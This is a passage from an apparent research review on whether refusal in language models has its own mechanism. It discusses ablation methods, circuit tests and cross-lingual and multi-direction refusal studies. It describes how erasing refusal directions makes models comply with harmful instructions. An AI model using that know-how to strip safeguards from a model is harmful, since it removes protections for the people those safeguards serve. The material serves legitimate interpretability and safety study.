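Compliance in Tajik can rise by only 8 points, so raw changes are hard to compare. Ivanova divides each change by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction tested on Tajik, this ratio is (0.991 − 0.920)/0.080, or about 0.89. For the Tajik direction tested on Tajik, it is 0. For the Bashkir direction tested on Bashkir, it is −1.30, because removing that direction made the model refuse more.

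Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, where the rise was 63% of the maximum possible. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. A direction derived from a language in which the model rarely refuses may be a noisy estimate of the same signal, and it may also have come from the wrong layer. The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at the layer used in the experiment, but resembled it more five to ten layers later.

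Strengthening refusal is more informative. Pushing activations along the English refusal direction cut compliance by more than half in both Bashkir and Tajik, so much of the refusal mechanism works in these languages when it receives a strong enough signal. In the toy model, H = X fails because the harm signal no longer tracks harm, while A = H largely still holds. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis would predict this sort of partial change. The remaining compliance, over 40%, suggests that something later in the network also differs or that the push was too weak. These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of related languages.

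### Refusal directions across checkpoints

Refusal directions carry over less well between checkpoints. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a base model's refusal direction has very low cosine similarity with those of its fine-tuned versions. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using three methods: imitating example responses, imitating responses that include safety reasoning, and learning to prefer good responses to bad ones. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from plain imitation and preference training were the most alike.

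Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method and not just the data. The comparison between the two kinds of imitation supports this, but preference training used a different dataset, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, so its effect could partly come from the data.

A changed direction doesn't by itself show that the mechanism changed. Suppose a layer has two activations, and later layers compute refusal from the first, which carries the harm signal. Retraining then moves the signal to the second activation, and later layers compute refusal from that instead. The old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0, but the model still refuses exactly the same prompts for the same reason.

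The result then depends on the choice of score. If the researcher keeps the old direction, every prompt scores 0 in the new model and the test fails. If they fit a new direction to predict the new model's refusals, the test may pass by construction. A better approach is to fit a direction in each checkpoint using human labels for harm, put the two scores on a common scale, and compare refusal rates at equal scores.

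The three versions of Llama that Nguyen and colleagues trained differed in behavior as well as in coordinates. They refused 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. The versions could differ in how they recognize harm or in how they turn that recognition into refusal, and only a comparison at equal harm scores could distinguish the two explanations.

### When a pass means little

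An invariance test may pass only because it has too few prompts to detect a difference. With 20 prompts per language, refusal rates of 95% and 75% would pass (z of about 1.8). Even with 200 prompts per language, the test would miss a true drop from 95% to 91% about two-thirds of the time.

Low power makes invariant causal prediction cautious, because the test fails to reject false candidate sets and the intersection of the accepted sets shrinks to fewer causes. But if a developer treats a pass as evidence that one harm score accounts for refusal in every language, low power makes that conclusion easier to reach, even when it is false. The developer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. In the hypothetical example, the rates of 95% and 94% are compatible with a true difference of up to about 5.5 points, so the study is too small if a difference of 3 points would matter.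 With 20,000 prompts per language, the same one-point difference would give a z of 4.4 and fail the test, even if a difference that small didn't matter.

Makou and colleagues report that their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed a smaller specialization.

More prompts don't help if the environments are badly chosen. Two English paraphrases may produce almost the same activations, in which case nearly every candidate mechanism passes. Pooling Spanish and Italian prompts provides more data, but the test can then no longer detect a difference between the two languages. Translation can also change how harmful a request is, and the effect of that change can look like a difference between languages.

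Searching for an invariant signal is riskier than testing one chosen in advance. Invariant risk minimization is a training method that looks for a representation on which the same predictor is best in every environment. It can be misled by signals that have nothing to do with the cause. Suppose two incidental signals, u and v, have these average differences between refused and answered prompts:

| | English | French | Korean |
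|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| v | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| u + v | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Neither signal, u or v, has a stable relation to refusal, but their sum differs by 4 between refused and answered prompts in both English and French. A method that uses data from only those two languages could therefore select the sum. The difference is not 4 in Korean, and no other weighted combination of u and v gives the same difference in all three languages.

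Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their linear setting, the method can rely on such combinations unless there are more environments than incidental features. In a non-linear setting, it can find a predictor that looks almost invariant during training but fails on data that differ enough from the training data. A language model has thousands of activations per layer, while researchers usually have only a dozen or so languages, so a direction found by searching for invariance needs testing in languages not used in the search.

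## Intervening on one component at a time

An invariance test compares ordinary runs of a model. It can suggest that refusal depends on a harm signal, but nobody changes the signal to see what happens. A more direct test has four steps:

1. Choose a component, such as an attention head, a direction or a circuit.
2. Choose a value to put in place of the component's output.
3. Run the model with and without the replacement, and compare how often it refuses.
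4. Compare its performance on everything that the replacement should leave alone.

The last step makes this a test of separability. Damaging the whole network would also stop it from refusing, so a drop in refusals is little evidence of a separable mechanism until the researcher knows what else changed.

### Necessity, sufficiency and off-target effect

Let r be the share of prompts that the model refuses, C the component, c₀ its replacement value in an ablation, and c₁ the value it takes on a harmful prompt. The score sₖ(x) measures how well the model does on prompt x of some other task k. Then

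necessity = r(harmful) − r(harmful, do(C = c₀))

sufficiency = r(harmless, do(C = c₁)) − r(harmless)

off-target effect on task k = average of |sₖ(x) − sₖ(x, do(C = c₀))|

Suppose a model refuses 96% of harmful prompts and 4% of harmless ones. Ablating the component lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 20%, so necessity is 0.76. Copying in the component's value from harmful prompts raises the refusal rate on harmless ones to 60%, so sufficiency is 0.56. Sufficiency can be at most about 0.92, the gap between the two original rates, so the patch recovers 0.56/0.92, or 61%, of the difference. Asiaee uses a measure of this kind, called patching recovery, for each pair of prompts.

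The off-target effect is the average size of the changes, regardless of their direction. If an ablation raises the scores of half the summaries by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1, the average score stays the same, but the off-target effect is 0.1.

A component can be sufficient without being necessary. In the first toy model, the harm signal H has a necessity and sufficiency of 1, and an off-target effect of e on usefulness. The main refusal route A also has a sufficiency of 1, but its necessity is 0 because the backup route takes over when A is removed.

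An experiment on mathematical ability shows how much the measured side effects of an intervention depend on which other tasks are tested. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers zeroed the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for math word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% on those problems and by 1.0% on general tasks. Zeroing five random heads lowered the word-problem score by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so the chosen heads clearly mattered more than most. But zeroing the chosen heads also lowered performance on plain arithmetic by 60.2%, more than on the word problems, so although they look separable from general ability, they are clearly not separable from arithmetic. Intervening on refusal might similarly impair a model's ability to sort abusive posts, which a standard set of general tests would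 probably not measure.

### What to put in the component's place

Removing a component from a network always means replacing its output with something, because later layers still need an input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several choices:

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, drawn at random.
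- Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

Terminology varies between papers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" to mean replacing a component's output with its output on a specific altered version of the same prompt. It also notes that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be 0.

A made-up example shows how much can depend on the choice. A component outputs 5 on harmless prompts and 9 on harmful ones, and the model refuses when the output is above 6. Later layers never received outputs below 3 during training, and such outputs garble the model's answers. Half of the reference prompts are harmful.

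| Replacement | Value | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Answers garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 5 | 100% | 0% | No |
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Mean of all prompts | 7 | 100% | 100% | No |
| Mean of harmless prompts | 5 | 0% | 0% | No |
| Resample from all prompts | 5 or 9 | 50% | 50% | No |

The component's necessity is 1, 0, 1 or 0.5, depending on the replacement. Zero ablation also produces a large off-target effect, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that refusal and ordinary answers share a mechanism.

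*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method for the same reason. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones outside their normal range. In the paper's experiments, a circuit needed more components to perform well when the components outside it were set to zero than when they were set to their means. Mean ablation can also introduce an unrealistic value, such as the 7 in the table, which the component never outputs on a real prompt. Resampling always uses real values, but they carry information about a different prompt.

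The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. When the ablation on Llama 3.1 8B was repeated with means instead of zeros, the losses were 36.3% on word problems, 55.4% on arithmetic and 1.0% on general tasks, close to the earlier figures. For refusal, a replacement value taken from harmless prompts is the easiest to interpret, because the ablation then tests what the model would do if this component responded as it does to a harmless request. A result that holds under two or three kinds of ablation is more convincing than one that holds only with zeros.

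### The claim that one direction mediates refusal

The best-known application of this test to a safety behavior is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. In each model, the researchers found one direction with high necessity and high sufficiency for refusal. Erasing it from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

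They also found that the ablation had little effect on the models' other capabilities. The main exception was a drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so the ablation may have affected a related behavior, such as declining to endorse a false claim.

Erasing a direction is a zero ablation, so the objection about arbitrary values applies, but it is less worrying here. In the multiple-choice experiment described earlier, harmless prompts in Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with a refusal direction, so zero is close to what that model computes for a harmless prompt. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, because the effects go both ways.

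The result is strong evidence that a developer could change refusal in these models with little effect on the abilities tested. It leaves open whether refusal is separable from recognizing harm, since a model can lose the ability to refuse and still represent a request as harmful. The claim of a single direction is less well supported, because later work found several, including distinct ones for 11 categories of refusal.

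### What observation, intervention and counterfactuals support

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim on the next, so decoding refusal from an activation doesn't show that changing the activation would change refusal. If h is an activation and y = 1 when the model refuses, an associational question is whether p(y given h) differs from p(y). An interventional question is whether p(y given do(h = h̃)) differs from p(y). A counterfactual question is what y would have been on one prompt x₀ if h had been h̃.

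Joshi and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues' work as an example of purely associational evidence described in causal language. That seems unfair, because erasing and adding a direction are interventions. The gap is in the paper's interventional evidence. Showing that one direction controls refusal doesn't rule out other directions that also control it. The direction may also mix several concepts, or work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. To close the gap, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the direction works on new kinds of prompt, that its effects are specific, and that interventions on it combine properly with the rest of the computation.

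They place necessity on the third level. In their account, a component is necessary on a particular prompt if the output would have been different without it. Determining this takes three steps: infer the outside factors that produced the actual run, change the variable, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step.

For a single activation, this seems too strict. As Asiaee notes, a network has no randomness of its own once the input and intervention are fixed. A researcher who also fixes the random choice of output tokens can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe what the model would have done. The difficulty is real for variables that researchers propose, such as recognition of harm. The question "Would the model have complied if it had not recognized the harm?" has no definite answer until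 someone specifies which activations count as recognition and what values they would have had instead.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues also found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This is a rough guide to how often readers might be misled, not a count of mistaken findings, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the initial classifications and relied on verbs such as "encodes", which don't always have a causal meaning.

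### Three formal tests of a circuit

Researchers who measure a drop in performance still have to decide how large a drop should count. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data give good reason to reject that hypothesis.

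**Equivalence.** The circuit should do as well as the whole model. Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's score on one input. The null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε

with ε = 0.1. The test statistic is the distance between ½ and the share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model. Since only the sign of Δ counts, a circuit that is very slightly worse on every input fails, while one that is much better on half and much worse on the other half passes.

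**Independence.** After researchers knock out the circuit, the rest of the network should retain none of the original model's information about the task. The null hypothesis is that the remaining network's score is statistically independent of the original model's. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect both linear and non-linear relations. To get a p-value, Shi and colleagues shuffle one set of scores many times and count how often the shuffled data show a stronger relation than the real data.

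**Minimality.** Every connection, or edge, in the circuit should matter. For an edge e, let δ(e) be the average size of the change in score when the researcher removes it. Nobody knows in advance which edges are useless, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and use the resulting change as a standard of comparison. The null hypothesis for each edge is

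P(δ(e) > δ(random added edge)) > 0.9

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the edge is probably unnecessary. They divide the significance level by m, the number of edges tested, so that a large circuit doesn't fail just because more tests create more chances for error.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were available for comparison. The other four came from trained models. GPT-2 small supplied the circuits for the name task and for a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Smaller transformers supplied the circuits for induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and for a docstring task, in which the model predicts the next variable name in a comment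 on a piece of code.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None (identical output) | Pass | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| Name task | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (0.00) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

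The docstring result is unclear because the paper reports it as a pass in the main text but as a fail in the appendix, where it also reports that fewer than half of the edges matter. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the name circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

The failures don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. In a more lenient test, the name and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits 90% of the model's size. Knocking out any of the four trained circuits also did more damage than knocking out an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. But one result again depended on the replacement value. When Shi and colleagues used activations from altered prompts as replacements, knocking out the entire model did less damage on the name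 and greater-than tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

### How close independence comes to separability

Of the three tests, independence most directly tests whether a behavior has its own mechanism. If a refusal circuit is solely responsible for refusal, nothing in the network without it should correlate with whether the original model refuses. Passing the test does not establish separability, for three reasons.

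A pass may occur because there was too little data to detect a dependence. The induction test used 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real dependence.

Independent scores also don't show that the model has lost an ability. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt, and a backup route still refuses every one after the researcher removes the main circuit. Both scores are always 1, and a constant is independent of everything, so the circuit passes the independence test even though removing it had no effect. To avoid this, the researcher needs a graded score, such as the probability of refusing, and should report necessity alongside the p-value. Conversely, the test can reject independence when the dependence is too small to matter, as it did for the greater-than circuit, whose measured dependence was 0.000 to three decimal places.

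Most importantly, the test covers only one task. A circuit that contained nearly the whole network could pass, because so little would remain outside it. The minimality test would identify edges that refusal doesn't need, but not edges that refusal shares with summarizing. A test of separability also has to check that removing the circuit leaves the network able to summarize as well as before.

The off-target effect works better for that half than the equivalence test does. A researcher can set the largest acceptable change in advance and check whether the whole confidence interval falls below it. The equivalence test, with summarizing as the task, would reject a perfect result. If removing the circuit had no effect on summaries, the two scores would always tie and P(Δ > 0) would be 0. Shi and colleagues met the same problem with the compiled circuits and left them out of the calculation.

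### Valid error rates under repeated checking

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests beforehand. In practice, people look at results as they arrive, stop when the answer seems clear, and search for failures. If someone checks a true hypothesis ten times at even intervals, each time at the 5% significance level, the chance of wrongly rejecting it at least once is about 19%.

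Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, corrects for this. The researcher first states which prompts and which interventions the claim is about, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The target is the average of Y over both. For a fixed number of tests n and an error rate δ, a standard interval extends on either side of the observed average by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, this is 0.030. To allow checking after every test, Asiaee divides δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the experiment runs. The interval at n = 2,000 then widens to 0.070.

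A second version gets narrower intervals by treating the test as a series of bets. To rule out the possibility that the true average is m, the researcher starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each test by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing Y. If the true average really is m, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. When it does reach 20, the researcher rejects m. Suppose that an explanation matches the model on every test and the researcher wants to rule out an average of 0.90. With λ = 0.5, each match multiplies the capital by 1.05, which brings it past 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's procedure starts with smaller bets and took 64 tests to certify a copy of a network as at least 90% faithful. The simpler method took 889.

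A search over many components needs a further correction. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so someone who tests them all and reports the best should divide the 5% significance level by 144. The capital then has to reach 2,880, which takes 164 perfect matches instead of 62.

On the name task, a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97% of the original behavior, and the betting method certified at least 95% recovery after 357 tests. A circuit of three heads recovered 96%, so these sufficiency scores barely distinguish a small part of the circuit from the whole.

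Asiaee also shows how much a score depends on the stated interventions. A simplified image classifier that kept 256 of 512 hidden units agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when that chance was 50%.

The method also lets a researcher test suspected failures more often without distorting the average. If one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the intended tests but 40% of those the researcher runs, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. This doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tests needed. In one comparison, sampling guided by past failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that fidelity was below a threshold, while plain random sampling needed 88.

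### When many circuits fit equally well

Certifying a circuit's score doesn't show that it is the only circuit with that score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 reproduced the behavior perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

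They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places where the network might implement it. They tested two of 56 algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

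Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The number of explanations fell as the network learned more logic gates at once, up to four, with no clear change after that. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may have fewer explanations than a network that computes only XOR. Nobody can list all their circuits to check, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

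The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A perfect circuit with one useless connection added is still perfect, so many of the 85 may be variations on a few. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. They suggest instead requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also recommend testing each explanation in several independent ways.

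Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation predicts what the network does and lets people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that describe the same motions in different terms. This reply works for refusal only if the competing circuits lead people to make the same edit. Suppose two circuits both reproduce refusal perfectly, but only one includes a neuron that the model also uses to sort abusive posts. Researchers would then reach opposite conclusions about whether refusal is separable from sorting, depending on which circuit they used.

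A developer can still answer the practical question by ablating a specified component in the full model and measuring both behaviors. The result depends only on the network, the prompts and the replacement value, so it is the same whichever circuit led the developer to choose that ablation.

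## Intervening on two components to test their independence

Ablating one component shows how a network behaves without it when everything else is intact, but not whether the effect depends on another component. In the first toy model, removing either refusal route alone leaves refusal at 1, so someone who ran only those two tests would conclude that neither route matters. Removing both brings refusal to 0. Separability is a relation between mechanisms, so testing it requires at least two interventions, made separately and then together.

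### The interaction contrast

Let L(A) be the number of percentage points by which the refusal rate on harmful prompts falls when a researcher removes component A, and define L(B) and L(A and B) in the same way. Then

interaction contrast = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

Here are two hypothetical results for a model that normally refuses 95% of harmful prompts:

| | Hypothetical 1 | Hypothetical 2 |
|---|---|---|
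| Loss from removing A | 30 | 30 |
| Loss from removing B | 20 | 20 |
| Loss from removing both | 50 | 90 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 40 |

In the first case, removing B causes a 20-point drop whether or not A is present. In the second, the drop is 20 points with A present and 60 without it, so each component partly makes up for the loss of the other. The contrast can also be negative. If removing both caused only a 30-point drop, B would contribute nothing once A was gone, which is what happens when B works entirely through A.

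Whether the contrast is 0 depends on the scale. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt, removing A multiplies the refusal rate by 0.7, and removing B multiplies it by 0.8, whether or not the other component has been removed. Removing both leaves a refusal rate of 56%. That is a loss of 44 points, while the separate losses sum to 50, so the contrast is −6. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add exactly and the contrast is 0. Large effects can also force a negative contrast, because the refusal rate can't fall by more than 100 points. If the separate losses were 60 and 70 points, the contrast could not be above −30.

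A large contrast can occur even when neither component influences the other. Suppose A and B each output 1 on a harmful prompt, neither receives input from the other, and the model refuses if the sum is at least 1. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both stops every refusal, so the contrast is 100 points. This interaction comes entirely from the threshold. To find out where an interaction arises, the researcher has to remove A and measure B's own output as well as the refusal rate.

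The contrast is also noisy because it combines four refusal rates. With 100 different prompts in each condition, the margin of error in the first hypothetical is about 16.5 points. Running the same prompts in all four conditions usually reduces this margin.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

When the two components are directions, researchers sometimes skip the joint intervention and check whether the directions are perpendicular. This works at the point of intervention. If r and v are perpendicular and have length 1, erasing v from an activation x leaves the amount of r unchanged:

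r · (x − v(v · x)) = r · x

But later layers compute from the altered activation. Suppose x has 1 unit along both r and v, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. The r component then becomes 1.5 in a normal run, but erasing v keeps it at 1.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect with two refusal directions. One was the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, the difference-in-means direction that Arditi and colleagues also used. On 128 harmful prompts, erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers, even though the two were exactly perpendicular.

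There is also a reason to doubt that the angle means anything in the first place. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from how a model chooses its next word. It compares its final activation λ with a vector γ for each word, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ). If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, every product λ · γ stays the same, and so does every prediction. The angles between word directions can change, though. With

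A = [1, 1; 0, 1]

the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Training depends only on the predictions, so it has no reason to prefer one version to the other.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely and in isolation. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They then define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Their estimate of it is

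⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

where Σ is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The estimate assumes that the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

This test isn't ready to use on refusal. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas researchers usually take harm and refusal directions from earlier ones. They also cite evidence that this kind of rescaling can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. In simulations from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), concepts tended to get nearly perpendicular directions, given enough dimensions, whether or not they depended on each other.

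The remaining overlaps can still be informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to the directions for 28 language pairs in three models. Most directions whose pairs had no language in common were nearly perpendicular, but the exceptions followed known similarities between languages. They concluded that languages are "largely separable but not independent". Pushing activations along these directions changed word probabilities but gave only limited control over the models' text.

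### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked how many directions control refusal. They searched for refusal cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding a few perpendicular basis directions with weights of zero or more. Every direction in a refusal cone should make the model refuse when added and weaken refusal when erased. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, all from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions had only weak effects, particularly in the smaller Qwen models.

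This is good evidence against the claim that only one direction controls refusal, but a five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms. Suppose a harmful prompt produces 1 unit along each of two perpendicular directions, a harmless prompt produces 0 along both, and the model refuses if the sum is above 1. The model has one refusal mechanism, which reads one sum. If someone erases the direction at an angle θ from the first of the two, the sum on a harmful prompt becomes

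1 − sin 2θ

The sum left after erasure is never above 1 for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, so erasing any direction in the cone stops the refusal. Adding 2 units of any direction in the cone to a harmless prompt raises the sum to at least 2 and causes a refusal. The cone has two dimensions because a range of directions contributes to the sum that the mechanism depends on.

### Representational independence

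To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues replaced the right angle with a condition on what happens under intervention. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer in a chosen set,

cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

Erasing either direction must not change how strongly the activations point along the other. Comparing every layer reveals indirect effects, such as the one where the next layer added half of v to r.

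They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition, both with each other and with the difference-in-means direction. Each affected refusal much more than a random direction did, although the ones they found later had weaker effects. When they erased these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the effect on refusal grew with each added direction, with diminishing returns after the fourth. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than erasing one, which suggests that the difference-in-means directions are copies of a single signal.

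The comparison between the two kinds of direction is the best evidence that the independent ones do different things. It does not show that their effects add up, because the published baseline is the effect of the difference-in-means direction, not the sum of the separate effects. Suppose three directions lower refusal by 40, 30 and 20 points on their own, and by 70 points together. Each may add something, but the joint effect is 20 points below the sum. Diminishing returns could occur because the directions overlap, because the later ones are weak, or because few refusals remain to be removed.

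### Limits of the criterion

Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of how strongly an activation expresses a direction, because it also depends on the activation's total length. If an activation has 3 units along r and 4 along v, its cosine with r is 0.6. Erasing v leaves the 3 units along r unchanged but raises the cosine to 1. The distortion is smaller in real activations, where a single direction accounts for little of the total length.

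The published comparisons also measure the cosine only at the last token. Attention moves information between positions, so erasing v could change r at an earlier token without changing it at the last one. The paper's appendix describes the search penalty somewhat differently, as an average over the instruction's tokens. That penalty covers only the first 90% of layers, so the directions could still affect each other in the remaining layers.

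A more basic problem is that the search selected for independence. Even the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, has 1,536 dimensions in its residual stream, so a search that rewards both control over refusal and independence may find suitable directions even if the model ordinarily refuses through one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that text added to a prompt could change the signal along one of the directions, but they optimized the text to do this, and ordinary prompts might never have the same effect. A better control would be to run the same search on a small network known to have only one mechanism for a behavior. If the search found "independent" directions there too, finding them in a language model would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

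The search also used the same example answers and refusals as targets for every direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They could have missed a separate mechanism that produces refusals in another style or for another reason.

Finally, independence among refusal directions says nothing about whether any of them is independent of general ability. Two directions could leave each other alone and both carry information that the model needs to sort abusive posts. Side effects are better evidence on this question. The table shows how many points each model lost on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, when the researchers erased either the difference-in-means direction or one that they had optimized to leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged:

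| Model | Score before | Loss, difference-in-means | Loss, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The optimized direction reduced the loss by 40% on average. Part of the damage from the difference-in-means direction therefore comes from other things the direction contains, not from removing refusal. Both kinds of direction still lowered the score in all seven models, so either refusal shares something with how models answer these questions, or the optimized directions still contain other things too. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, neither kind of direction changed any model's score by more than 2.7 points.

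### What a double dissociation would require

Recognizing harm and refusing are different behaviors, so a researcher can measure both under each intervention. Neuropsychologists use this design with patients to look for a pattern called a double dissociation. If one patient has lost the ability to speak but still understands language, and another can speak but no longer understands it, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. In a language model, one intervention would change refusal without affecting recognition, and another would do the opposite.

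The second half is too strict if recognition is a cause of refusal. The first toy model would fail the test because changing its harm signal also changes refusal, even though the two have separate equations.

A fair test therefore combines two interventions. The researcher changes the harm signal while holding the refusal signal at its original value, then checks whether the model's judgment of harm changes while its refusals stay the same. A full dissociation would also need the opposite result, in which changing the refusal signal alters refusals but not the judgment. Both results would have to come from the same model and prompts, and hold whether the researcher strengthens or weakens the signal. The measure of judgment also can't depend on words that the refusal signal makes more likely.

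### Steering the harm and refusal directions

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues meets some of these conditions. They used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1. Their test asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. On harmless prompts, intervening with the harm direction changed the answer, while intervening with the refusal direction generally didn't.

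However, "No" is also a natural way to refuse. The refusal direction might not change the model's judgment, or it might make the word "No" more likely, and on harmless prompts the result would look the same either way. The two can be distinguished on harmful prompts, where Zhao and colleagues show in their conference slides that the model normally answers "Certainly" and that pushing along the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". It is more likely that the direction promotes the word than that the model now considers a request for a bomb harmless. In an online discussion of the work, a member of the team confirmed that the "refusal rate" plotted for this task is the rate of answering "No", and described the direction as eliciting refusal words that depend on the context.

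Asking the question in two ways would separate the explanations. For a harmless prompt, they predict:

| Question | Normal answer | If the push changes the judgment | If the push promotes "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this cause harm? | No | Certainly | No |
| Is this safe? | Certainly | No | No |

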